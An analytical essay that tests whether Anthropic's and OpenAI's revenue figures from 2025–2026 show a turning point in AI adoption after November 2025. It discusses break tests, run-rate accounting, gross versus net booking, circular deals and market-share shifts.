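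A real turning point can take years to recognise. US productivity growth picked up around 1995, and many economists credited computers. Yet Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen wrote that as late as 1998 "there was no real evidence of any change in the underlying trend" (quoted in van Norden, 2010, *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*). Opinion shifted only around 2000. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, then applied break tests to productivity in US durable goods manufacturing and found strong evidence of a change. Van Norden later repeated the test on simulated data and found weaker but still good evidence, with a p-value of about 0.01 instead of Hansen's 0.002.

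Van Norden also estimated how long detection takes, using Canadian productivity, which grew by 1.4 percent a year. If that rate doubled, a test designed for recent breaks would need about six quarters to have an even chance of detecting the change. If it rose by half, the test would need about five years. AI revenue grows so much faster that a large change should be detectable sooner, but a modest one could easily go undetected for a year or more.

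Later corrections to the data can undo a finding too. Tests on the Canadian figures published at the time showed strong evidence of a change in early 1999, but a revision in May 2002 removed that evidence. Much of what outsiders know about AI companies' revenue comes from leaks and rounded announcements, so a turning point found in those figures could also disappear once they are corrected.

### Faster growth without a break

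Suppose a company's chatbot revenue is $100 million a quarter and grows by 10 percent each quarter, while its coding agent revenue is $1 million a quarter and doubles each quarter. Both growth rates stay constant, but total revenue grows by 11 percent in the next quarter, 15 percent in the fourth and 34 percent in the seventh, because coding agents make up a growing share of it. On a logarithmic chart the total bends upwards, and someone who saw only the total might look for an event that caused the bend.

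A break test would probably report a turning point even if there wasn't one. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that if a trend curves upwards smoothly and the series is long enough, a break test will reject a constant rate and pick a break date, although nothing happened on that date. One team of climate researchers, using data up to 2023, couldn't detect an acceleration in global warming, while another, using data up to 2024, reported one with over 98 percent confidence. Vera-Valdés tested for a curve instead of a break and found one in all five major temperature records.

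A curve becomes detectable later than it begins. Vera-Valdés repeated the tests as each month of data arrived, and one test first detected acceleration in mid-2023 in one record, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third. In the other two records, it still hadn't detected acceleration by the end of 2025, after correction for the repeated testing. All five records cover the same planet, so the differences come from how each group measured it. We should expect at least as much disagreement between measures of AI use.

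Separate figures for each product would solve much of this problem. If coding agents were already doubling every quarter before November 2025 and kept doing so, a rise in the company's total growth rate would not be evidence of a turning point in coding agents.

### Choosing the date afterwards

Willison's two dates, November 2025 and April 2026, and the February 2026 announcement by O'Laughlin and colleagues fall in three successive quarters. If six growth rates vary only at random, there is a 5 percent chance that every rate from the start of 2026 on is higher than every earlier rate. The chance rises to 14 percent if the split can come at the start of any of the three quarters.

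November was more plausibly fixed in advance than the other dates. Willison named it before anyone had seen revenue for 2026, but he named April in late May because of revenue. A test of April therefore needs data from after May, or a correction for choosing the date from the data. Fowler's endorsement of November counts for less, because by May several months of news about AI companies' sales could have influenced anyone choosing a date.

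Testing repeatedly until a result appears is another way of searching. Vera-Valdés ran each test on 432 overlapping periods and raised the critical value to keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent. An analyst who checks a company's growth every month and writes an article when the p-value falls below 0.05 rarely makes this correction.

Delays make it harder to predict when revenue will respond. A programmer who subscribes pays straight away, but a large company may run a trial, wait for next year's budget and then sign an annual contract. The seller's accounts spread that contract evenly over its term, so $1.2 million signed in January appears as $100,000 a month. Run-rate revenue could jump in January while recognised revenue climbs over several quarters. Allowing for a delay is reasonable, but choosing its length to fit the data amounts to choosing the date of the turning point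 to fit the data.

Price changes are harder to spot in revenue data when they reach existing customers only at renewal, as with Anthropic's move to token prices. Suppose new terms raise every customer's bill by 50 percent, a quarter of customers renew each quarter, and nobody joins, leaves or changes how much they use. Revenue grows by 12.5 percent in the first quarter, then by 11, 10 and 9 percent, and then stops growing. For a year, a single price rise looks like a higher growth rate. Token use per customer would show the difference because it would stay flat.

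Rewording a survey question, as the US Census Bureau did with its question to firms about AI, can make the share answering yes jump suddenly. The best protection is to ask some respondents the old question and others the new one for a while, and measure the gap between their answers. Without that overlap, only changes measured under the same wording are comparable.

Work software may well also grow faster at the start of a year for reasons unconnected with AI, because office work slows in late December and picks up in January, and many companies start new budgets then. The usual remedy is to compare each month with the same month in earlier years. Claude Code had no earlier winter to compare with, and even with one later winter it will be hard to separate seasonal growth from a turning point.

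### What a comparison group adds

Some of these problems affect everyone who uses AI at work, and a comparison group can remove them. Suppose the log growth rate of programmers' token use rose from 0.20 a quarter before November 2025 to 0.45 after it, while that of other office workers rose from 0.20 to 0.30. The holidays, new budgets and excitement about AI presumably affected both groups. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the office workers' rise of 0.10 from the programmers' rise of 0.25, which leaves 0.15 to be explained by something specific to programming, such as better coding agents.

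The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Similar growth for several quarters beforehand suggests this but doesn't prove it. A price change that affects only coding tools, or an employer's leaderboard for engineers, would also affect the difference between the groups and look like the effect of better models. And if agents spread quickly to other office work, as O'Laughlin and colleagues expected, the comparison group benefits too, so the calculation understates the agents' effect.

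Comparing many groups can make up for having data from only a few dates. If we had figures for programmers and 19 other occupations, and growth in use had risen most among programmers, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 20, even with only one observation before the suspected turning point and one after. This assumes that programmers were otherwise no more likely than the rest to see a large rise, which is doubtful because their use of AI was already changing fast.

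Where no suitable group exists, researchers can try to measure the other influences directly. Vera-Valdés adjusted the temperature records for El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, and for the sun's activity. For AI revenue, researchers would adjust for prices, working days and the number of salespeople, but each adjustment means estimating another effect from the same data, and six growth rates are too few to estimate several.

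### Early growth and the ceiling

Investors also want to know how large the market will become, but they can't tell from early growth. The two logistic curves and one exponential curve below all start at 1 and roughly double every quarter at first.

| Quarters since the start | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
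| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

Although one market is ten times the size of the other, the two logistic curves differ by 6 percent after three quarters, which is less than the rounding in many revenue announcements. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) explains that when an S-curve has only begun, the fit is too uncertain for forecasters to use, and that by the time the fit is good, most of the growth has already happened.

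Marketing researchers ran into this problem with the Bass model, which Frank Bass proposed in 1969 to predict sales of new products. It assumes that some people adopt a product on their own and others copy them. If N people out of a possible m have adopted, the number of new adopters per period is (p + q × N/m) × (m − N), where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. When p is zero, total adoption follows a logistic curve. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van Den Bulte and Lilien examine a suspicious pattern in studies that used such models. The estimated ceiling, m, was often close to the number of people who had already adopted by the last observation, and the estimate of q tended to fall as researchers added later data.

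*Forecasting* (2020) reports a similar bias in fitted logistic curves, which tend to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. It recommends preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. So a fitted curve that shows coding agents close to saturation would be weak evidence that they are.

A curve that closely fits past data can still give unreliable forecasts. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic curves fitted to French Covid cases from March 2020. All of them explained more than 99 percent of the variation, but their forecasts depended heavily on the last few days of data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, concluded that no one can precisely forecast the peak and end of an epidemic while it is still spreading. For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, *Simple framework for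 real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the peak in new cases.

Product growth is also hard to interpret because the first people to adopt a product may differ from those who come later. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues that if early adopters are a distinct group, their behaviour provides no information about the ceiling on adoption, and fitting a logistic curve to it gives only "spurious certainty". The programmers who took up coding agents in the winter of 2025–26 could write code, check the results and often choose their own tools. Most accountants can't write code, so we couldn't work out how many of them will adopt agents even from a perfect record of how fast programmers did.

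## What do the revenue figures of AI companies measure?

Until late October 2026, outsiders knew about sales at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly from run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue. The simplest version is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Recognised revenue is what accounting rules allow a company to book for a period that has ended. Anthropic published its recognised revenue when it filed for a stock market listing on 26 October, so we can now check its earlier announcements against those figures.

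Suppose a company's revenue is $100 million in January and grows by 15 percent a month. In December it reaches $465 million, so the annual run-rate (December's revenue times 12) is $5.6 billion, but revenue for the year is only $2.9 billion. The following year's revenue will be $5.6 billion if growth stops and $15.5 billion if it continues at the same rate. Faster growth widens the gap between the run-rate and the year's revenue, with the December run-rate at 1.3 times the year's revenue when growth is 5 percent a month and 2.3 times when it is 20 percent.

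Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of about $9 billion, while its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). OpenAI started 2026 with a run-rate of $20 billion, and Quartz (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. The run-rates are 2.0 and 1.5 times the annual revenues, respectively. Steady growth of about 15 and 9 percent a month would produce these ratios, so gaps of this size don't indicate that the run-rates are exaggerated.

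Anthropic's $30 billion run-rate, which Ike Brannon criticised, dates from 6 April. From April to September the company's revenue was $28.5 billion, nearly as much as the run-rate implied for a full year. The run-rate was far too low as a forecast, though nobody could have known that from the figure alone.

### How Anthropic calculates its run-rate

Anthropic reportedly annualizes its revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscription income. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews got this formula from "a person familiar with the matter", and Willison (2026) quoted it on 31 May. The Run-Rate Revenue in Anthropic's prospectus may not follow the formula exactly.

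Every 28-day period contains four weekends, when offices use less software, so the periods are easier to compare than calendar months. With calendar months, a company that sold the same amount every day would seem to shrink by almost 10 percent between January and February. But the formula also magnifies anything unusual. If a customer spends an extra $100 million on a single project, the run-rate rises by $1.3 billion.

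Software companies have traditionally annualised revenue from subscriptions, which commit customers to paying for some period. Customers who pay by the token can usually cut back at any time, so a run-rate based largely on token sales is a less reliable guide to the coming year's revenue.

### The announcements against the accounts

The table sets four of Anthropic's run-rates beside its recognised revenue for the same quarter, multiplied by four.

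| Run-rate dated | Run-rate ($ billion) | Quarter | Revenue in the quarter ($ million) | Four times that ($ billion) | Run-rate as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 9 | Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 8.2 | 110% |
| February 2026 | 14 | Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 18.9 | 74% |
| May 2026 | 47 | Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 46.2 | 102% |
| July 2026 | 65 | Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 67.8 | 96% |

The figures for the last two quarters come from the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figure is the first half's $16,286 million minus the second quarter. The figure for late 2025 agrees, within rounding, with the year's total minus the third quarter's $1,382 million and the $1.16 billion that *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives for the first half of 2025. Anthropic announced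 the first three run-rates itself, and the $65 billion run-rate comes from press reports.

Most of the differences come from timing. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the average annualized pace for the whole quarter, which a growing company usually reaches around the middle. The $9 billion run-rate is for December, about a month later, so it should be higher. Revenue was growing by roughly 14 percent a month, so a 10 percent gap is unsurprising. The July run-rate is a little low, as expected, because it comes from early in its quarter.

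February looks worse, with a run-rate 26 percent below the quarter's average pace, because Anthropic announced it on 12 February. The 28 days behind it fell mostly in January, and sales then rose very fast. Willison (2026) lists the announcements with their dates, which allows a rough check. If each run-rate describes the middle of the 28 days before its announcement, and revenue grew at a steady rate from one announcement to the next, including the $30 billion run-rate announced on 6 April, then first-quarter revenue comes to about $4.8 billion. Anthropic later filed $4.73 billion.

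Only the May run-rate seems slightly high. Anthropic said late that month that it had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month", so the figure was based on sales centred on mid-May at the latest. Because revenue was still rising, we would expect the run-rate to be at or below the quarter's average pace, but it was 2 percent above. Announced sales may have run slightly ahead of the revenue recognised in the accounts, but the dates are too vague to tell by how much.

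This is good evidence that Anthropic's announcements matched its books, but it isn't an independent check on the books, because both sets of numbers presumably come from the same billing records and would share any errors in them. Anthropic also chose when to announce its run-rates, so the series may have skipped less flattering months. It announced the February and May figures alongside funding rounds, and the April figure alongside a deal with Google and Broadcom. The company totals don't separate coding agents from Anthropic's other products.

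Anthropic's filing of 2 November left its run-rate on 31 October blank. A later filing gave a run-rate of $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). There are no quarterly accounts to compare it with yet, but if that pace holds, fourth-quarter revenue should be about $20 billion.

### Sales through cloud companies

Many businesses buy Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services they already use. If a customer pays $100 this way and the cloud company keeps $16, Anthropic can book $100 as revenue and $16 as a cost (gross booking), or book only $84 as revenue (net booking). Anthropic keeps $84 either way. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books gross and counts the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI books only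 its own share of certain partner sales.

US accounting rules allow both, depending on whether the developer is the "principal" in the sale or the cloud company's supplier. The test is roughly who controls the service before the customer gets it. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, based on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

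The choice between gross and net booking makes a modest difference for Anthropic. A Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* found that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of sales made through them, and that these sales were half of its revenue in 2025. Net booking would therefore reduce its revenue by about 8 percent. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a range of 6 to 10 percent.

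Gross booking makes even less difference to growth. If the share of sales going through cloud companies rose from 30 to 50 percent, gross revenue would grow only about 3 percent more than net revenue over the whole period. Gross booking can make Anthropic look somewhat larger than it is, but it can't have produced a turning point in revenue that more than doubled in a single quarter.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

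In September 2026, Reuters, Axios and others reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported a much lower figure, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion. The higher number came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI didn't respond to Reuters, so the revision rests on anonymous sources, but several news organisations had them and the accounts agree. The figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

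The explanation is plausible only if OpenAI's arrangements with its partners differ greatly from Anthropic's. For the partners' share to reach $20 billion a year, they would have to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's models annually if they kept 16 percent of each sale, or $25 billion if they kept 80 percent. So either OpenAI receives a small part of what its partners' customers pay, or the $70 billion included something else. Reuters' source said only that the discrepancy "mainly" came from the comparison with Anthropic.

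Whether Anthropic or OpenAI was bigger that autumn depends on whether revenue is counted gross or net. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion gross, slightly less than OpenAI's grossed-up $70 billion. Subtracting 8 percent for net booking leaves about $62 billion, well above OpenAI's $50 billion. The gross figures are closer to what customers spend on each company's models, and the net figures are closer to what each company receives. Mixing them is worse than using either, because a chart of the $40 billion that OpenAI expected to exceed in early September, then the $70 billion, then the $50 billion would show a boom and a collapse within about five weeks, and neither happened.

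### Audits, leaks and estimates

The most reliable revenue figures come from audited annual accounts. An independent auditor checks samples of contracts and payments and whether the company has followed the accounting rules. US regulators require such accounts in a prospectus, so Anthropic's 2025 revenue has been audited. Its quarterly figures for 2026 were prepared under the same rules but are unaudited, and the company may still correct them. Investors can sue over serious misstatements in a prospectus, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to be careful. But the regulator doesn't vouch for the numbers, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

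Leaks vary more in reliability. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion comes from audited documents that reporters obtained, so it is better evidence than a run-rate the company might announce. Leaks about Anthropic's quarterly revenue have also been accurate. Before Anthropic's filing, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* correctly gave $4.73 billion for the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion for the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written before the filing was amended, discusses Bloomberg's figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, which was 1 percent too low.

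The same leak was less accurate about profit. It put the adjusted operating margin at 11 percent, but the company reported 15 percent a few days later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Leaked forecasts are even less reliable. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a projection of $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter, about 6 percent below the result. It seems reasonable to rely on a leaked revenue figure for a quarter that has ended, but to be more careful with run-rates, profits and forecasts.

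Analysts' estimates depend on their assumptions. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and high enough margins, to justify its $965 billion valuation. The calculation shows what investors would have to believe, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic will earn that much. An estimate of past revenue is more useful because a later filing can prove it wrong.

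Even correctly booked revenue may not last. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That share of first-half revenue would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. These customers paid, so the money is evidence of demand, but Anthropic may have to give up such sales if it enforces its policies. The estimate covers only the violations the company has found.

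### When a supplier invests in its customer

AI developers buy much of their computing from companies that also invest in them, and critics call these deals circular. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on the cloud company's computers. The developer's revenue doesn't change, because money from investors isn't revenue and computing is a cost. The cloud company's revenue rises by $10 billion over the time it supplies the computing. If it had given the developer the money for nothing, accounting rules would generally require it to subtract the $10 billion from its sales, but here it received shares in return. Circular deals can therefore inflate the reported sales of cloud and chip companies much more directly than those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

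They can still raise a developer's revenue indirectly. If the developer uses that $10 billion of computing to serve customers who pay $8 billion, the $8 billion is real revenue from outsiders, but some of those customers might not have bought at a price that covered the cost of the computing. New computing can also let a company serve customers it had been turning away. Its growth would then speed up because supply had increased, even if demand had not changed.

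Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, as Ehsan notes. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. Other businesses supply that money when they buy Claude there, so the revenue is less circular than it may sound. Revenue is circular in the strict sense when an investor or supplier buys the product for its own use. Microsoft, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and had planned to spend $1 billion a year on Anthropic's technology. That is about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, so even several such customers would account for little of the total.

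The larger concern is who bears the losses if growth disappoints. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). A separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). This borrowing does not count as revenue for Anthropic, but it lets Anthropic use chips it would otherwise have to finance itself.

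The headline total for a computing deal can also exceed what the parties have committed to. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel with ninety days' notice, so only about three months' payments, or $3.75 billion, are secure at any time. SpaceX can book the rest as revenue only as it supplies the computing.

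## Did revenue growth change after November 2025?

Anthropic's revenue growth rose sharply at the start of 2026, stayed high for two quarters and then returned to its earlier rate. OpenAI's growth did not follow this pattern. The table shows Anthropic's quarterly revenue since the start of 2025 and its growth over the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Growth | Log growth rate |
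|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 376 | | |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 109% | 0.74 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 76% | 0.56 |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% | 0.39 |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 132% | 0.84 |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 144% | 0.89 |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 47% | 0.38 |

The figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from documents described by Fortune (2026). Those for the first and fourth quarters are calculated from totals in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. Revenue was $4,585 million for all of 2025 and $2,545 million for the first nine months, which leaves $2,040 million for the fourth quarter. Subtracting the second and third quarters from the nine-month total leaves $376 million for the first.

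Revenue growth slowed in the second half of 2025, including in the fourth quarter, when the supposed turning point occurred. That quarter is a poor test of the November models because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 only about five weeks before it ended. Revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew by 47 percent, one percentage point less than in the fourth quarter of 2025.

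### A jump or a new growth rate?

The surge was large, but it was a turning point only if the higher growth lasted, and the figures don't show that it did. Anthropic's log growth rate averaged 0.56 in the three quarters before the start of 2026 and 0.71 in the three after it, equivalent to 76 and 103 percent a quarter. In a permutation test, six of the 20 ways to choose three of the six rates give a difference at least this large, so the one-sided p-value is 0.30.

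The test result depended on third-quarter revenue. If it had exceeded $24.2 billion, all three of the later rates would have been higher than all three of the earlier ones, and the p-value would have been 0.05. At the end of June, with only two rates after the break, the p-value was 0.10, the lowest possible with so little data. Anyone who declared a turning point that summer had a strong pattern as evidence, but no test of these quarterly figures could have confirmed it.

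Adding earlier data barely strengthens the evidence that growth increased. capefearadvisors reports quarterly revenue of $197 million for what appears to be the end of 2024, which adds a growth rate of 91 percent and lowers the p-value to 0.26. The evidence is weaker for other break dates. If the break is set at the start of October 2025, average growth is slightly lower afterwards than before. If it is set in April 2026, when Willison thought revenue had reached its inflection point, the averages are almost identical (0.63 before and 0.64 after).

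The surge was still real. If Anthropic's revenue had kept growing by 48 percent a quarter, it would have reached $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it was 2.6 times that. Growth sped up sharply in the first half of 2026, then returned to about its earlier rate.

### Ten times a year

The step nearly disappears when growth is measured over whole years. Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was about ten times the $197 million of a year earlier. If sales stay at October's pace, revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 will be about $20 billion, another tenfold increase. Growth in 2024 was similar. The run-rate rose from about $87 million in January of that year to $1 billion by its end, according to InterCapital, an investment firm.

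Revenue that grows tenfold a year at a steady rate grows 78 percent a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew faster than that in early 2025, slower in the autumn, much faster in the first half of 2026 and slower again after June. If fourth-quarter revenue is $20 billion, the average quarterly log growth rate since the start of 2026 would fall to 0.57, almost the same as before 2026. If revenue instead keeps growing by 14 percent a month, as it did in October, it would reach about $23 billion for the quarter and the average would be 0.61.

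People who see November as a turning point could reasonably reply that the new models may have prevented a further slowdown. A company's growth usually slows as it gets bigger, and Anthropic's had slowed for two quarters in a row. They may well be right, but Anthropic's revenue alone can't test this because it doesn't show what would have happened without the models. Extending the 2025 slowdown in a straight line is a poor guide, since it has revenue shrinking by the third quarter of 2026, which hardly anyone would have forecast.

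The choice of trend matters a great deal to investors. capefearadvisors calculated that carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward gives about $82 billion in revenue for the following year, while the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the filing gives $193 billion. It concluded that six quarters of history were too few to show which was more likely. The lower projection now looks too pessimistic, because a full year at October's pace would bring in $81 billion without further growth.

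### When the surge began and ended

Run-rates show the timing more precisely than quarterly revenue does. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives $4 billion for July 2025, and Willison lists the dated announcements up to April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives $65 billion for the end of July 2026, and Ehsan calculated about $71 billion for the end of September. The monthly rates below are approximate, especially for periods that start or end in May, because Anthropic gave no exact date for its $47 billion figure.

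| Period | Run-rate ($ billion) | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| July to end of December 2025 | 4 to 9 | 17% |
| End of December to 12 February 2026 | 9 to 14 | 37% |
| 12 February to 6 April | 14 to 30 | 55% |
| 6 April to mid-May | 30 to 47 | 42% |
| Mid-May to end of July | 47 to 65 | 14% |
| End of July to end of September | 65 to 71 | 4% |
| October | 71 to 81 | 14% |

Revenue growth had picked up by mid-February at the latest and was fastest between then and early April. This timing is consistent with programmers trying the new models over the holidays and taking them to work in January, but also with companies starting new budgets that month. The surge was mostly over by the end of May, around the time Willison published his argument for product-market fit.

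In mid-October, Blodget (2026) estimated in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that monthly revenue had barely grown between July and September. The later filings mostly support this. The run-rates imply revenue of about $5.4 billion in July and $5.9 billion in September, and an August figure between the two brings the three months to the reported total. But growth recovered in October, as Mowshowitz had expected. One good month is weak evidence of a new trend, especially when the run-rate formula magnifies it, and Ehsan points to a warning in the filing that run-rate growth could slow, possibly by a lot.

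The November claim was mainly about coding agents, so the few available figures for Claude Code alone are a better test. Anthropic (2025) said in September 2025 that Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. According to InterCapital, its annualized revenue was $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion by February 2026. That is growth of roughly 32 percent a month before November and 37 percent after it, but the dates are too vague to show whether growth sped up. Claude Code was growing rapidly well before the release of the models that supposedly made coding agents work.

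Claude Code doesn't account for most of Anthropic's early surge either. Between the end of 2025 and mid-February, it added at most $1.5 billion to the company's revenue run-rate, which rose by $5 billion in total. The rest came from other sales, which include Claude models used in other companies' coding tools, so programming's full contribution may have been much larger than Claude Code's alone.

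Claude Code's growing share of revenue could also have raised the company's total growth rate, but only modestly. If Claude Code made up about a sixth of revenue at the end of 2025, and it and the rest of the business each kept growing at their earlier rates, total growth would have risen from 48 percent to about 56 percent in the next quarter, but it rose to 132 percent.

### OpenAI's surge came later

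The November claim also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's revenue didn't surge that winter. Its run-rate rose from $20 billion at the start of 2026 to $40 billion in early August, a figure that co-founder Greg Brockman gave in an internal message, according to Axios. That is growth of about 10 percent a month, close to the roughly 9 percent that OpenAI's 2025 figures imply.

The quarterly figures are consistent with this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on an anonymous source, puts third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter and almost three times that of a year earlier. Those figures imply revenue of about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI reportedly took in about $5.7 billion in the first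 quarter of 2026, though this figure is less certain. If it's right, OpenAI's revenue grew by only 18 percent in the second quarter, while Anthropic's grew by 144 percent.

OpenAI's revenue growth sped up in the summer and then stopped. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annual run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations. That run-rate is $12.5 billion a quarter, so fourth-quarter revenue should still be 25 percent higher than third-quarter revenue. Almost all of that increase would come from growth that had already happened by September.

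The report blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI introduced that model only in November, so it can't explain two flat months unless revenue rose in October and then fell. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a simpler account from insiders that customers hadn't increased their spending, which describes what happened but doesn't explain it. The Straits Times reported as recently as 11 November that OpenAI was regaining momentum while Anthropic slowed, but the October and November figures make the reverse look more likely.

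### Did the market grow, or did customers switch?

Some customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but market growth contributed more to Anthropic's gain. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. OpenAI's total revenue in the second quarter was about $6.7 billion and still rising, so customers leaving OpenAI can't plausibly have supplied most of that increase.

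We can roughly separate market growth from Anthropic's gain in share by treating the companies as the whole market. Their combined revenue grew 3.8-fold, from about $4.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $18.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's share grew 2.2-fold, from 29 to 63 percent. Multiplying the two gives Anthropic's 8.4-fold revenue growth, and market growth accounts for a little over 60 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. The companies book cloud sales differently, but this changes the result very little.

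Anthropic's share could rise without customers leaving OpenAI. Many customers may have been new to AI, or may have kept their OpenAI spending the same and spent more on Anthropic. Anthropic was also gaining share long before November. *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, which put Anthropic's share of company spending on language models at 40 percent, up from 12 percent in 2023. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so the 40 percent estimate may be too high.

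OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew somewhat faster than its earlier growth would suggest. If both companies had kept growing at their average 2025 rates from the third quarter of that year, they would have taken in about $22.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. They took in $27 billion, or 19 percent more. OpenAI's revenue was within about 5 percent of what its 2025 growth rate would have produced, so nearly all the excess came from Anthropic.

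Other sellers are harder to include. Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools, buy models from Anthropic, so adding their revenue to Anthropic's would count some of the money twice. Google Cloud grew by 103 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ehsan, but some of that growth came from selling computing to Anthropic, so it is a poor measure of how much customers spend on Google's own models.

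Evidence of switching has been clearer since the summer. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out, while OpenAI has cut prices aggressively to win developers. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens in mid-August and Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked ninth. Forlini reports that Google's new Neon model was taking share there by early December. OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate how much revenue has moved, because its users can switch more easily than most companies and a cheap model can process many tokens for little money.

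If customers switch providers this easily, a surge at one company is weak evidence of a turning point for AI products as a whole. A slowdown at one company can also mislead. Anthropic grew slowly in the summer, but OpenAI had its best quarter of the year, and the two companies' combined revenue still grew by 48 percent that quarter.

### What caused the surge?

The change in enterprise pricing is the alternative explanation that is hardest to separate from better models, because Anthropic made it in the same month. As companies renewed their contracts and moved from seats that included usage to API prices, their bills could rise without any increase in usage.

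For the new contracts to explain growth in the first quarter of 2026, they would have had to add 57 percent to revenue, enough to turn growth of 48 percent into 132 percent. At least 30 percent of Anthropic's revenue in August 2025 came from Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which bought models to build into their own products rather than seats for staff. Suppose that share held, all other customers were on the old contracts, and a quarter of those customers renewed at the start of the quarter. The renewing customers' bills would then have had to rise more than fourfold. Some heavy users may have seen increases like that, since Willison's own use would have cost eleven times as much at API prices as his subscriptions did. But an average fourfold increase across all renewing customers, including those who barely used their seats, seems very unlikely.

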